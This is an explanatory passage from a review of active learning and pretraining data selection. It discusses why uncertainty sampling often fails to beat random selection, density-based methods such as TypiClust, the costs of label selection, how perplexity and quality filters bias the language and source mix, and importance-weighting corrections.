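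No method consistently beat random selection on any of the four datasets. On the sports questions, least confidence did slightly better than random with one older network, but every method tested with LXMERT did worse. Starting with more labels helped active learning but didn't make it better than random selection, so a lack of initial labels can't explain the failure. Core-set selection spreads its choices out and still didn't consistently beat random, so near-copies in a batch can't fully explain the failure either.

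One setting left little room for improvement. When the model already had labels for half of VQA-2, adding the entire other half raised accuracy by only 2%.

### Dataset maps and collective outliers

To find the cause, Karamcheti and colleagues used dataset maps, which Swayamdipta and colleagues had introduced in 2020. A map requires labels for the whole pool. The developer trains a model on it for several passes and records, after each pass, the probability that the model gives to each correct answer. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability. Here are three invented examples:

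| Question | Probability of correct answer, passes 1–4 | Confidence | Variability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Learnable | 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Never learned | 0.02, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

In the visual question answering datasets, 25–30% of the examples had low confidence and low variability, like the last row. Earlier work had attributed such examples to labelling errors, but these datasets had too few errors to explain them all. Karamcheti and colleagues read 100 of the hard examples from each large dataset, and every one belonged to a recognisable group. In VQA-2, the questions required reading text in the image or knowing facts from outside it, such as what a car's emblem stands for. In GQA, the questions had several right answers ("What is on the shelf?") or required a long chain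 of reasoning.

These groups are called collective outliers. Each question looks normal on its own, but together they form a subproblem that the model can't learn from the data it has. Uncertainty scores keep ranking these questions highly because the model's uncertainty about them stays high however many it trains on. Core-set selection picks them because the model never learns good embeddings for them, so they continue to appear far from everything already labelled.

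The maps showed that many of the questions the active learning methods selected early had a confidence below 0.25, and that the methods selected easier ones only as those ran out. Random selection took hard and easy questions in proportion to their shares of the pool.

Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the examples with the lowest product of confidence and variability and reran the experiments. When they removed half of the pool, active learning was up to two to three times as sample-efficient as random selection. The advantage was smaller when they removed 25%, and smaller still at 10%.

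This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others. As the table shows, very easy questions also have a low product, because their variability is low. If 25–30% of the pool is collective outliers, removing 50% must also remove many other questions, probably easy ones. Active learning gained more when the cut went from 25% to 50%, so removing outliers may not be the only reason for the improvement.

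A developer also can't use this remedy in advance, because drawing the map requires the labels that active learning is supposed to make unnecessary. Karamcheti and colleagues present removing the outliers as a diagnosis, and suggest that future work redraw the map after each round from the labels collected so far. Which questions are outliers also depends on the model. A model that can read text in images could learn from questions about signs and number plates.

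### Labels that outlast the model

People often keep a labelled dataset for longer than the model that selected it. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) tested whether the selected data still helps a later model. The study used three text classifiers, a support vector machine and two neural networks (a CNN and an LSTM). Each classifier selected up to 20% of the pool by entropy or by disagreement between models, and all three were then trained on each selection. The study repeated this on four datasets, with ten runs per result.

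When the same model selected the data and learned from it, active learning beat random selection in 39 of 64 comparisons (60.9%). It won all 16 comparisons on one dataset, where the task is to separate objective statements from subjective ones, but only 23 of 48 on the other three datasets.

When one model selected the samples and a different model trained on them, active learning beat random sampling in 48 of 128 comparisons (37.5%). The worst case was a CNN trained on customer reviews that a committee of LSTMs had selected. It reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 74.1% when trained on the same number of random reviews.

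Results were better for finding names of people, places and organisations in text. On one dataset, a simpler model's score rose from 73.8 to 75.5 when it selected its own training sentences, and to 75.4 when a neural network selected them. Part of the reason may be that every word in a sentence has a label, so even a poorly chosen sentence contains some useful labels.

Lu and colleagues found the same mismatch problem on tabular data. An earlier benchmark had ranked uncertainty sampling below a more complex method, and they traced that ranking to the benchmark's use of logistic regression to select samples for a support vector machine. Logistic regression draws a straight boundary, so the samples it is least sure about can lie far from the support vector machine's curved boundary. On one dataset, uncertainty sampling with these mismatched models averaged 80.5%, compared with 89.3% for random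 selection. Using the same model for selection and training gave better results on 22 datasets.

Labelling random samples is therefore the safer choice for text classification if the developer expects to replace the model. Adding some random samples to every batch would be a compromise, though neither study tested it.

### Typical samples first, uncertain ones later

The number of labels explains some of the disagreement. Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, analyse a pool with an easy region and a hard one, each learned separately. In their example, the easy region holds 80% of the data, and a model needs ten times as many labels to make the same progress in the hard one. With m₁ labels in the easy region and m₂ in the hard one, the error is

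E = 0.8 · exp(−m₁) + 0.2 · exp(−0.1 · m₂)

where labels are counted in arbitrary units. Suppose a developer has labelled m samples at random, so that m₁ = 0.8m and m₂ = 0.2m. Differentiating E gives the reduction in error per extra label in each region:

| Labels so far (m) | Easy region | Hard region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.019 |
| 4.7 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

Labelling another easy sample helps more than labelling a hard one until m reaches about 4.7. After that, hard samples are the better choice because the model has little left to learn from the easy region. Sorscher and colleagues similarly found that, when pruning labelled data, it is best to keep easy examples if the pool is small and hard ones if it is large.

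Hacohen and colleagues turned this into TypiClust, a method that uses density instead of uncertainty. It computes embeddings with a model trained without labels and divides the pool into clusters. From each of the largest clusters without a labelled sample, it picks the sample with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours. With 1 to 10 labels per class per round, TypiClust clearly beat random selection on several image datasets, while the older strategies only matched random selection or did worse.

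When TypiClust chose just ten CIFAR-10 images to label, a classifier that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection. Ten random images cover only about 6.5 of the ten classes on average, and a classifier can't be expected to recognise a class it has no label for. But TypiClust also beat random samples with equal numbers from each class, so class coverage can't explain the whole improvement.

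Better uncertainty estimates don't fix uncertainty sampling when there are few labels. Hacohen and colleagues trained a network on all of CIFAR-10's labels and used its margins to choose samples for a new network, which did even worse than with ordinary uncertainty sampling. The noise in the usual estimates may help by making the choice more random.

Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, combine the two approaches. They choose the set of samples S that maximises

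(1/N) · Σ U(xₙ) · max k(xₙ, x′)

where U is the model's uncertainty about each of the N samples in the pool, k is a similarity between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over the samples x′ in S. A sample scores well if it is close to many samples that the model is unsure about and that no earlier choice already covers.

When there are few labels, the method flattens the predicted probabilities until the model's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out labels. U is then nearly the same everywhere, so the formula favors samples that cover many others. As labels accumulate, the probabilities become sharper and k becomes narrower. Each sample then covers little besides itself, so the formula favors uncertain samples.

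The table gives the average gain or loss in accuracy against random selection, in points, on three image datasets.

| Strategy | CIFAR-10, few labels | CIFAR-100, few | ImageNet, few | CIFAR-10, many labels | CIFAR-100, many | ImageNet, many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.4 | −0.3 | +1.8 | +2.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Core-set | −2.7 | −4.5 | −6.6 | −10 | −9.6 | −12 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | +3.3 | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −9.9 |
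| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +5.5 | +11.2 | +3.0 | +2.1 | +2.0 |

The ranking of Margin and TypiClust reverses on all three datasets as the number of labels grows. This is partly because Bae and colleagues set the limits between "few" and "many" labels by hand, to match where each kind of strategy tends to win. The results for Uncertainty Herding don't have this weakness, as it beat random selection in all 13 combinations of dataset and budget they tested, by 0.8 to 11.2 points.

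A developer using one of the simpler strategies has to know when to switch, which varies with the task and the model. Hacohen and colleagues left predicting the right moment to future work. Hacohen and Weinshall later proposed a test called SelectAL in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023). It requires retraining the model many times and holding back some of the scarce labels for validation. Bae and colleagues tried to reproduce it but found its estimates too inconsistent to use.

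### Embeddings and pre-trained models

Text shows a similar shift from typical to uncertain samples. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (Rauch, Wirth and colleagues, 2025) computed embeddings with seven language models, five of them strong and recent, and trained a logistic regression on top for ten classification tasks. TypiClust was the best way to choose about the first 250–300 samples to label, after which random selection caught up. The advantage of choosing the initial samples with TypiClust usually disappeared within five to ten rounds, whichever strategy chose the later samples.

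In those later rounds, margin, entropy and BADGE won most of their pairwise comparisons, while core-set selection lost about 85% of its comparisons. The best strategy depended on the task. Margin came first 76–94% of the time on three simpler tasks, such as sorting news articles into four topics. It rarely came first on harder tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 kinds, where entropy and BADGE did better.

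According to the paper's subtitle, embedding quality "dictates" which strategy succeeds, but the results support a weaker claim. BADGE came first more often with most of the better embeddings, while margin did well with all of them, so the task seems to have mattered at least as much as embedding quality. Win rates also don't show the size of each win, so a strategy that always leads by 0.1 points has a perfect win rate even though it saves hardly any labels.

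Choosing which samples to label might help strong pre-trained models less, since they already do well with random samples. Luccioli and colleagues give this as one reason why DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, needed only 10–20% fewer labels with their method than with random selection. Another reason they give is that DistilBERT is overconfident, which makes its uncertainty scores less useful. The 10–20% figure comes from a single run.

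Other results suggest the opposite for small budgets. In Bae and colleagues' experiments with few labels, Uncertainty Herding gained the most, 7.4 and 11.2 points, on the two datasets where every model was pre-trained. Rauch and colleagues also found that better embeddings tended to increase TypiClust's early lead. Pre-training may therefore reduce the benefit of choosing uncertain samples but make typical ones easier to find.

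### When the choice pays for itself

Selection saves money if the labels it saves are worth more than the additional work of testing, retraining and scoring.

The cost of labels for testing is the hardest to avoid. Lowell and colleagues point out that a developer can't tell whether a strategy is working without a large random sample of labels for comparison, and buying one defeats the purpose. Suppose that on 10% of test samples, exactly one of two classifiers is right. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about √(0.1/n) for n test samples, so distinguishing a 1-point gain from chance takes about 4,000 labels. That is more than the labelling budget for most of the tasks Rauch and colleagues used.

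A small early trial may also mislead. Lowell and colleagues found that a strategy's early success didn't reliably predict its later success, and that replacing one standard set of word embeddings with another noticeably changed their results.

Smaller batches require more retraining. Buying 6,275 labels in batches of 25 takes 251 rounds. If the model is retrained from scratch after every round, with one pass over the labelled data each time, it processes 790,650 examples in total, 126 times as many as in one pass over the final set. At the speeds Luccioli and colleagues measured, DistilBERT would process that many in under six minutes and gradient-boosted trees in a few seconds. For a model with billions of parameters, 126 times as much training would be prohibitive.

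Rauch and colleagues avoid most of this computation by leaving the language model unchanged. They compute each text's embedding once, so in each round they only need to retrain and apply a logistic regression. The drawback is that the language model never adapts to the task.

Cheap labels from language models further strengthen the case for random selection. With gradient-boosted trees, Luccioli and colleagues' method saved at least 4,450 labels. That would save $4,450 if a person charged $1 per label, but only $4.45 if a language model's labels cost a tenth of a cent each, which is less than the cost of a few minutes of a developer's time. The case for careful selection is therefore strongest where a language model's labels aren't good enough and an expert, such as a radiologist, has to spend several minutes on each label.

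## What goes wrong when selection favours or discards unusual examples?

A filter that favours unusual examples also collects mislabelled, garbled and unlearnable ones. If it discards unusual examples instead, it also removes examples from dialects, small languages and specialist subjects. Either mistake can have little effect on an average test score, because the affected examples may be only a small part of the test.

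### Faulty items among the hardest ones

Favouring unusual examples can greatly increase the share of junk in the selected data. Suppose 2% of 10,000 web pages are garbled, and 90% of the garbled pages are in the tenth of the pool with the highest perplexity. A developer who keeps only that tenth gets 1,000 pages, of which 180, or 18%, are garbled.

With labelled data, the problem grows as the model improves. Suppose 30 of 1,000 examples have wrong labels, and a developer selects every example on which the model disagrees with the label. If the model disagrees with all 30 wrong labels, the selection contains:

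| Model's accuracy on the other 970 | Correct labels selected | Wrong labels selected | Share of selection with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 194 | 30 | 13% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 98% | 19 | 30 | 61% |

As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes of its own but the wrong labels remain, so they make up a growing share of the hardest examples. Mindermann and colleagues got poor results from selecting the highest-loss images when some labels were wrong, which fits this pattern. Uncertainty sampling has a related weakness, because it keeps selecting collective outliers, which are groups of questions that a model can't learn.

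Favouring unusual text can still work on a clean enough pool. Ankner and colleagues got their best average scores on the Pile by keeping the half with the highest perplexity. The Pile comes largely from curated sources, so its highest-perplexity text probably contains less junk than the highest-perplexity text in a raw web crawl.

### Shifts in the mix of sources

Ankner and colleagues found that the same filter nearly doubled the shares of two web sources in the Pile, Pile-CC and OpenWebText2. It cut the shares of PubMed Central (biomedical papers), ArXiv (scientific preprints) and GitHub (code) to a third or less of their original values.

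Because the selection is half the size of the pool, a source whose share doubles has lost no text, and a source whose share falls to a third has lost five-sixths of its text. The filter therefore removed hardly anything from the two web sources and at least five-sixths of the papers and code from the other three.

The filter kept the highest perplexities, so most of the papers and code it removed must have had below-average perplexity for the Pile. Code repeats the same constructions, and the reference model's training data included plenty of both papers and code. A perplexity filter can therefore remove a technical field's texts for being predictable as well as for being unusual.

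When Ankner and colleagues kept the middle of the ranking on Dolma, web text also gained at the expense of specialist text, but less than on the Pile. Dolma's perplexities form a single symmetric peak on a logarithmic scale, whereas the Pile's form several. When a pool mixes very different sources, a single cut-off partly sorts documents by source instead of by quality.

### Small languages and rare terms

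For languages, the outcome can depend on how much of each language the pool happens to contain. The token-frequency filter of Seo and colleagues treated Chinese text as noise only while it was scarce next to English. They repeated the test with Turkish:

| Turkish text relative to English | Turkish text flagged |
|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 13% |

Turkish fared better than Chinese when it was scarce, probably because it uses the Latin alphabet and so shares more tokens with English, but it recovered more slowly. Seo and colleagues call the two results consistent, yet at a 20% share the filter still flagged Turkish at twice the random rate of 10%, while it flagged Chinese at close to 10%. A perplexity filter could behave differently, since foreign text can fall at either end of a perplexity ranking.

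Seo and colleagues also tested whether rare technical terms would cause the filter to remove a text. They inserted invented words, each made of two rare tokens, into 1,000 blocks of 512 tokens from near the middle of the ranking, then checked whether the blocks stayed in the middle half. All of them did with six invented words, 91% with eight, and 67% with nine. In Wikipedia articles, the title appears only about once per block, so Seo and colleagues conclude that the filter handles rare terminology well.

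That conclusion is too generous. An article on organic chemistry contains many rare terms besides its title. The test blocks also started near the middle, far from the point where the filter would remove them. Once blocks began to drop out, three more words were enough to remove a third of them.

### Whose writing a quality filter rejects

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality classifier used for GPT-3 and ran it on 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. The classifier had learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random pages in Common Crawl. School newspapers suit the test because they are all the same kind of publication, and census data describes how the schools' neighbourhoods differ.

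The classifier gives each article a score from 0 to 1. Gururangan and colleagues averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and estimated the effect of each factor with the others held constant. In the table, 1 point is 0.01 on the classifier's scale.

| Difference between schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely rural county instead of entirely urban | −6.9 points |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 points |
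| Home values twice as high | +1.0 point |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 points |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. Suppose one public school's county is 50 percentage points more rural than another's, its area has 40 percentage points fewer graduates, and its home values and student numbers are a quarter of the other's. Its articles would score about 9 points lower. Under the noisy threshold that GPT-3's developers used, a drop from 0.35 to 0.26 would cut an article's chance of selection from about 1.1% to 0.7%.

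An article's topic mattered more to its score than the school's neighbourhood did. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The schools are not a representative sample, because they all used the same website template.

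Gururangan and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with other standards of quality, because the preference might be easier to defend if the scores measured good writing. They found no significant difference in scores between about 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and a large difference would probably have been detected with that many articles. On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. They varied a great deal with the essay question, and essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 67 points higher than those on the question used for comparison. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than fan fiction.

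Gururangan and colleagues measured scores but trained no models on the resulting data, so their study doesn't show how much the rejected text would have improved a language model. They also studied a classifier rather than a perplexity filter. A perplexity filter whose reference model was trained on Wikipedia also favours text that resembles Wikipedia, so a similar bias is likely, though its size could be quite different.

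Classifiers trained to prefer other kinds of text make different mistakes. Seo and colleagues trained one to prefer simple explanations and instructions with answers, as in DCLM, over ordinary web pages. It gave well-written news about companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic a 0% probability of being a preferred text, and gave a nonsensical script 100%. They suggest the classifier learned to treat news as low quality because the web pages contained a lot of it and the preferred texts almost none.

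### Correcting a chosen sample with weights

A chosen sample also misrepresents the pool when a developer uses it to measure something. Suppose a pool holds 900 common items, on which a model's loss is 1, and 100 rare ones, on which it is 3. The average loss over the pool is 1.2. A developer who draws 50 items of each kind and takes a plain average gets

(50 × 1 + 50 × 3) / 100 = 2.0

Importance weighting corrects this by counting each item as many times as the number of pool items it represents. Each common item represents 900/50 = 18 items, and each rare one represents 100/50 = 2:

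(50 × 18 × 1 + 50 × 2 × 3) / 1,000 = 1.2

The calculation is harder in active learning, because the selection probabilities change after each choice and the method can't choose an item twice. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* shows that simply dividing by the selection probability gives the wrong answer in this setting, and derives weights that are right on average. If the pool has N items and M of them receive labels, the item chosen at step m gets the weight

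v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1 )

where q is the probability with which the method chose that item at that step. With random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. The weights are also all 1 if the whole pool receives labels.

The correction requires every unlabelled item to have some chance of selection. If the method could never choose the 100 rare items in the example, the weighted estimate would average 0.9 instead of 1.2, because the total would leave out the rare items' losses. Most acquisition functions don't meet this requirement because they always select the highest-scoring item.

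A developer can fix that by sometimes choosing at random, but the weights then become very unequal, which makes the estimate noisy. Suppose the method picks at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the top item. For the first of 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the top item would get a weight of about 0.1 and any other item a weight of about 9.

Well-chosen probabilities have the opposite effect. If the chance of choosing an item is proportional to its loss, a single item is enough to get the exact average loss. In the example, the losses add up to 1,200, so a rare item has a probability of 3/1,200 and a weight of 0.4, and its weighted loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. A common item has a weight of 1.2, so its weighted loss is also 1.2 × 1 = 1.2. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but a method that tends to choose high-loss items can come closer to the right answer than random selection.

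Most work on active learning ignores the bias. The paper's review of the 15 most-cited studies that built on a well-known method for images found that only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

### When the correction makes the model worse

Ignoring the bias may have done little harm, because better estimates don't always produce better models. But the weights clearly helped when *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* fitted a straight line to data that followed a curve. The unusual points pulled the unweighted line away from the bulk of the data, while the weighted line came close to the one fitted to the whole pool.

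The weights raised test loss a little and lowered accuracy slightly more when a neural network of about 80,000 parameters was trained to classify handwritten digits, with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. They made no difference or did slight harm in variations with pictures of clothing, balanced classes or a different type of network.

The paper's explanation is that two errors partly cancel. Active learning chooses hard samples, which makes the measured loss too high. Overfitting makes it too low, because a flexible network fits the samples it trains on better than new ones. In the example above, choosing 50 items of each kind raised the average loss from 1.2 to 2.0. If training then lowers the loss by 0.8 on those 100 items but not on the other 900, the plain average falls to 1.2, close to the pool's new average of 1.12. The weighted average would be 0.4, which is much too low,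 because weighting corrects for the choice of samples but not for overfitting.

Measurements of both errors fit this account. Overfitting was small compared with the selection bias for the straight line, but for the digits the two were of similar size with opposite signs. This is good evidence that the errors offset each other in the measured loss, but weaker evidence that the offset made the network more accurate. Weights may also matter less to a flexible network because it can fit nearly every training sample regardless of weight.

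The paper recommends the correction when a model is unlikely to overfit or when classes are very unbalanced. It recommends it most strongly for testing a finished model, since overfitting to the training samples is then no longer an issue. A single pass over a huge corpus causes little overfitting, so by this reasoning weights should do less harm in pre-training than they did to the small network. But developers who deliberately increase a rare language's share don't want weights that undo the increase. Weights also can't restore documents that a filter has discarded.

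### Models that select data for later models

Developers now use language models to select much of the text that later models are trained on, either by measuring perplexity or by having the models grade documents. If each model gives higher scores to text like its own training data, every generation could learn from a narrower range of text than the last.

Suppose 10% of the pool is in a rare style, and a filter keeps documents in that style half as often as others. The style then makes up 5.3% of the selection. If developers of the next generation of models apply an equally biased filter to that selection, the share falls to 2.7%, and one more round brings it to 1.4%. But if every generation filters a fresh crawl in which the style still makes up 10%, the share stays at 5.3%. The loss compounds only if the narrowed data affects later selections. This could happen because developers reuse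 filtered corpora, because text written by the models fills the web, or because a model trained on narrower data becomes a more biased filter.

Whether selection narrows the data also depends on which perplexity band is kept. Keeping the examples with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on the pool reinforces whatever is already common. Narrowing is counteracted if the highest-perplexity examples are kept instead, because a style becomes harder to predict as it gets rarer, which makes it more likely to be selected. However, this also selects any junk in the pool.

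Sachdeva and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 in which models got worse when trained repeatedly on model-generated data. They attribute this mainly to a loop that amplifies each model's bias towards text like its training data. These studies support the concern only indirectly, because a model that selects human writing can leave things out but doesn't add errors of its own to the text.

The evidence against narrowing is also indirect. A model trained on the 10% of C4 that Ask-LLM rated highest did better than one trained on the full corpus, so one round of selection by a model can help. Sachdeva and colleagues also compared five graders of different sizes that had the same pre-training data. The topics these graders rated highest varied much more than those favoured by perplexity filters built on the same family of models. The rank correlations between the graders' scores ranged from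 −0.11 to 0.42, compared with 0.63 to 0.84 for the perplexity filters. Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that a grader's bias comes more from its prompt and later training than from its pre-training data.

Graders that disagree are less likely to remove the same documents everywhere. This protects variety only if developers use different graders, and some of the disagreement may be noise. Sachdeva and colleagues observed that graders with very different rankings can lead to equally good models. They did not test a second generation, in which a model trained on selected data selects data in turn, so they leave open whether graders could interrupt this loop by rejecting poor machine-written text.

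### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Deduplication should come before scoring, because a reference model trained on the pool can score a spam page as typical if the pool contains many copies of it. Besides this reasoning, the order is supported in part by results from D4, which worked significantly worse when Tirumala and colleagues did not recompute the clusters after removing duplicates. Deduplicating first doesn't directly protect rare text, but it stops repeated templates from defining what counts as normal.

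Developers can prevent the shifts seen on the Pile by setting a separate threshold for each source or language. For example, keeping the best half of each source leaves the mix unchanged. The average gain may be smaller, however, because some of the improvement on the Pile may have come from the extra web text. Ankner and colleagues leave it to future work to test how pruning affects tasks related to the sources that lost the most.

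Messmer and colleagues trained a separate quality classifier for each language so that the biases of one language would not affect another. Data problems do differ between languages. The team removed 37.1% of the Arabic samples from one of their training collections because these contained a placeholder for unknown characters, compared with 5.5% of samples across all 20 languages. A classifier trained only on exam questions, which in German came mostly from driving tests, gave worse results than no filter.

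In their experiments, they also varied the selection rate by language, keeping 10% of the documents in Chinese, German and French, 56% in Arabic and 65% in Danish, so that each language had roughly 70 billion tokens or more. The filter helped in all five languages, though less in Arabic and Danish. But the dataset they released keeps 10% in every language. For Danish, that would leave about 11 billion tokens, so a Danish model trained on 119 billion tokens, the length of their longest single-language runs, would need about 11 passes over the data. Their experiments don't show that such a strict filter helps in Danish.

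When a pool-based score penalises a kind of text for being scarce, developers can change the data used to calculate it. Seo and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of GitHub code when they counted token frequencies, then filtered Dolma as before. The model's score for symbolic problem solving rose from 11.1 to 12.2, closer to the 13.2 it reached without a filter, and its average rose from 9.2 to 9.5. Using only the spread of the frequencies, σ, without their mean raised the symbolic score to 12.4 but lowered the average to 8.7. The differences in the average are small enough to be noise.

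Dropping both extremes of the perplexity ranking worked well on Common Crawl and Dolma but not on the Pile. It also removes valid text at both ends, so it needs to be combined with separate thresholds.

Including a random share of the pool guarantees that no kind of document is excluded completely. Messmer and colleagues tested this in Chinese, German and French by replacing 5% or 10% of the filtered text with unfiltered text. The table gives each version's average rank across the tests, where lower is better.

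| Filter | No unfiltered text | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on embeddings | 5.16 | 5.09 | 5.40 |
| fastText | 7.51 | 8.66 | 7.17 |

Adding a random share of documents to the filtered data showed no consistent benefit or harm, but the tests were general and would hardly detect the return of a dialect. A random share also gives rare text little protection. If a dialect makes up 0.1% of the pool and the filter rejects all of it, a 5% random share of a 100-billion-token run would contain about 5 million tokens of the dialect. The random share is more useful for measurement, because it gives every document a known chance of selection and shows developers what the filter removes.

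Reading samples takes little time and can expose a bad filter before anyone trains a model on its output. Messmer and colleagues printed the highest-scoring page out of 10,000 for each of their methods. The classifier on embeddings, which gave the best results, gave the highest score to an encyclopedia entry about a county in Iran. A method based on similarity to the closest good example gave the highest score to an advertisement for renting rubbish containers, and the models trained with that method ranked slightly below those trained without a filter.

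Documents just above and below the cut-off are the most informative for setting it, because a small change in the threshold would add or remove them. Someone who knows the language has to read them, as native speakers did for ROOTS. A few documents are not enough to find a small group. If a dialect makes up 1% of the discarded documents, a reader needs a random sample of about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing even one in that dialect.

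Rare groups need separate tests because they barely affect the average. If a group makes up 1% of the test data and the model's loss on it rises from 3 to 4, the average loss rises by only 0.01. A developer can test the same number of documents from every language or subject, look at each result separately, and use importance weights to calculate the overall average.
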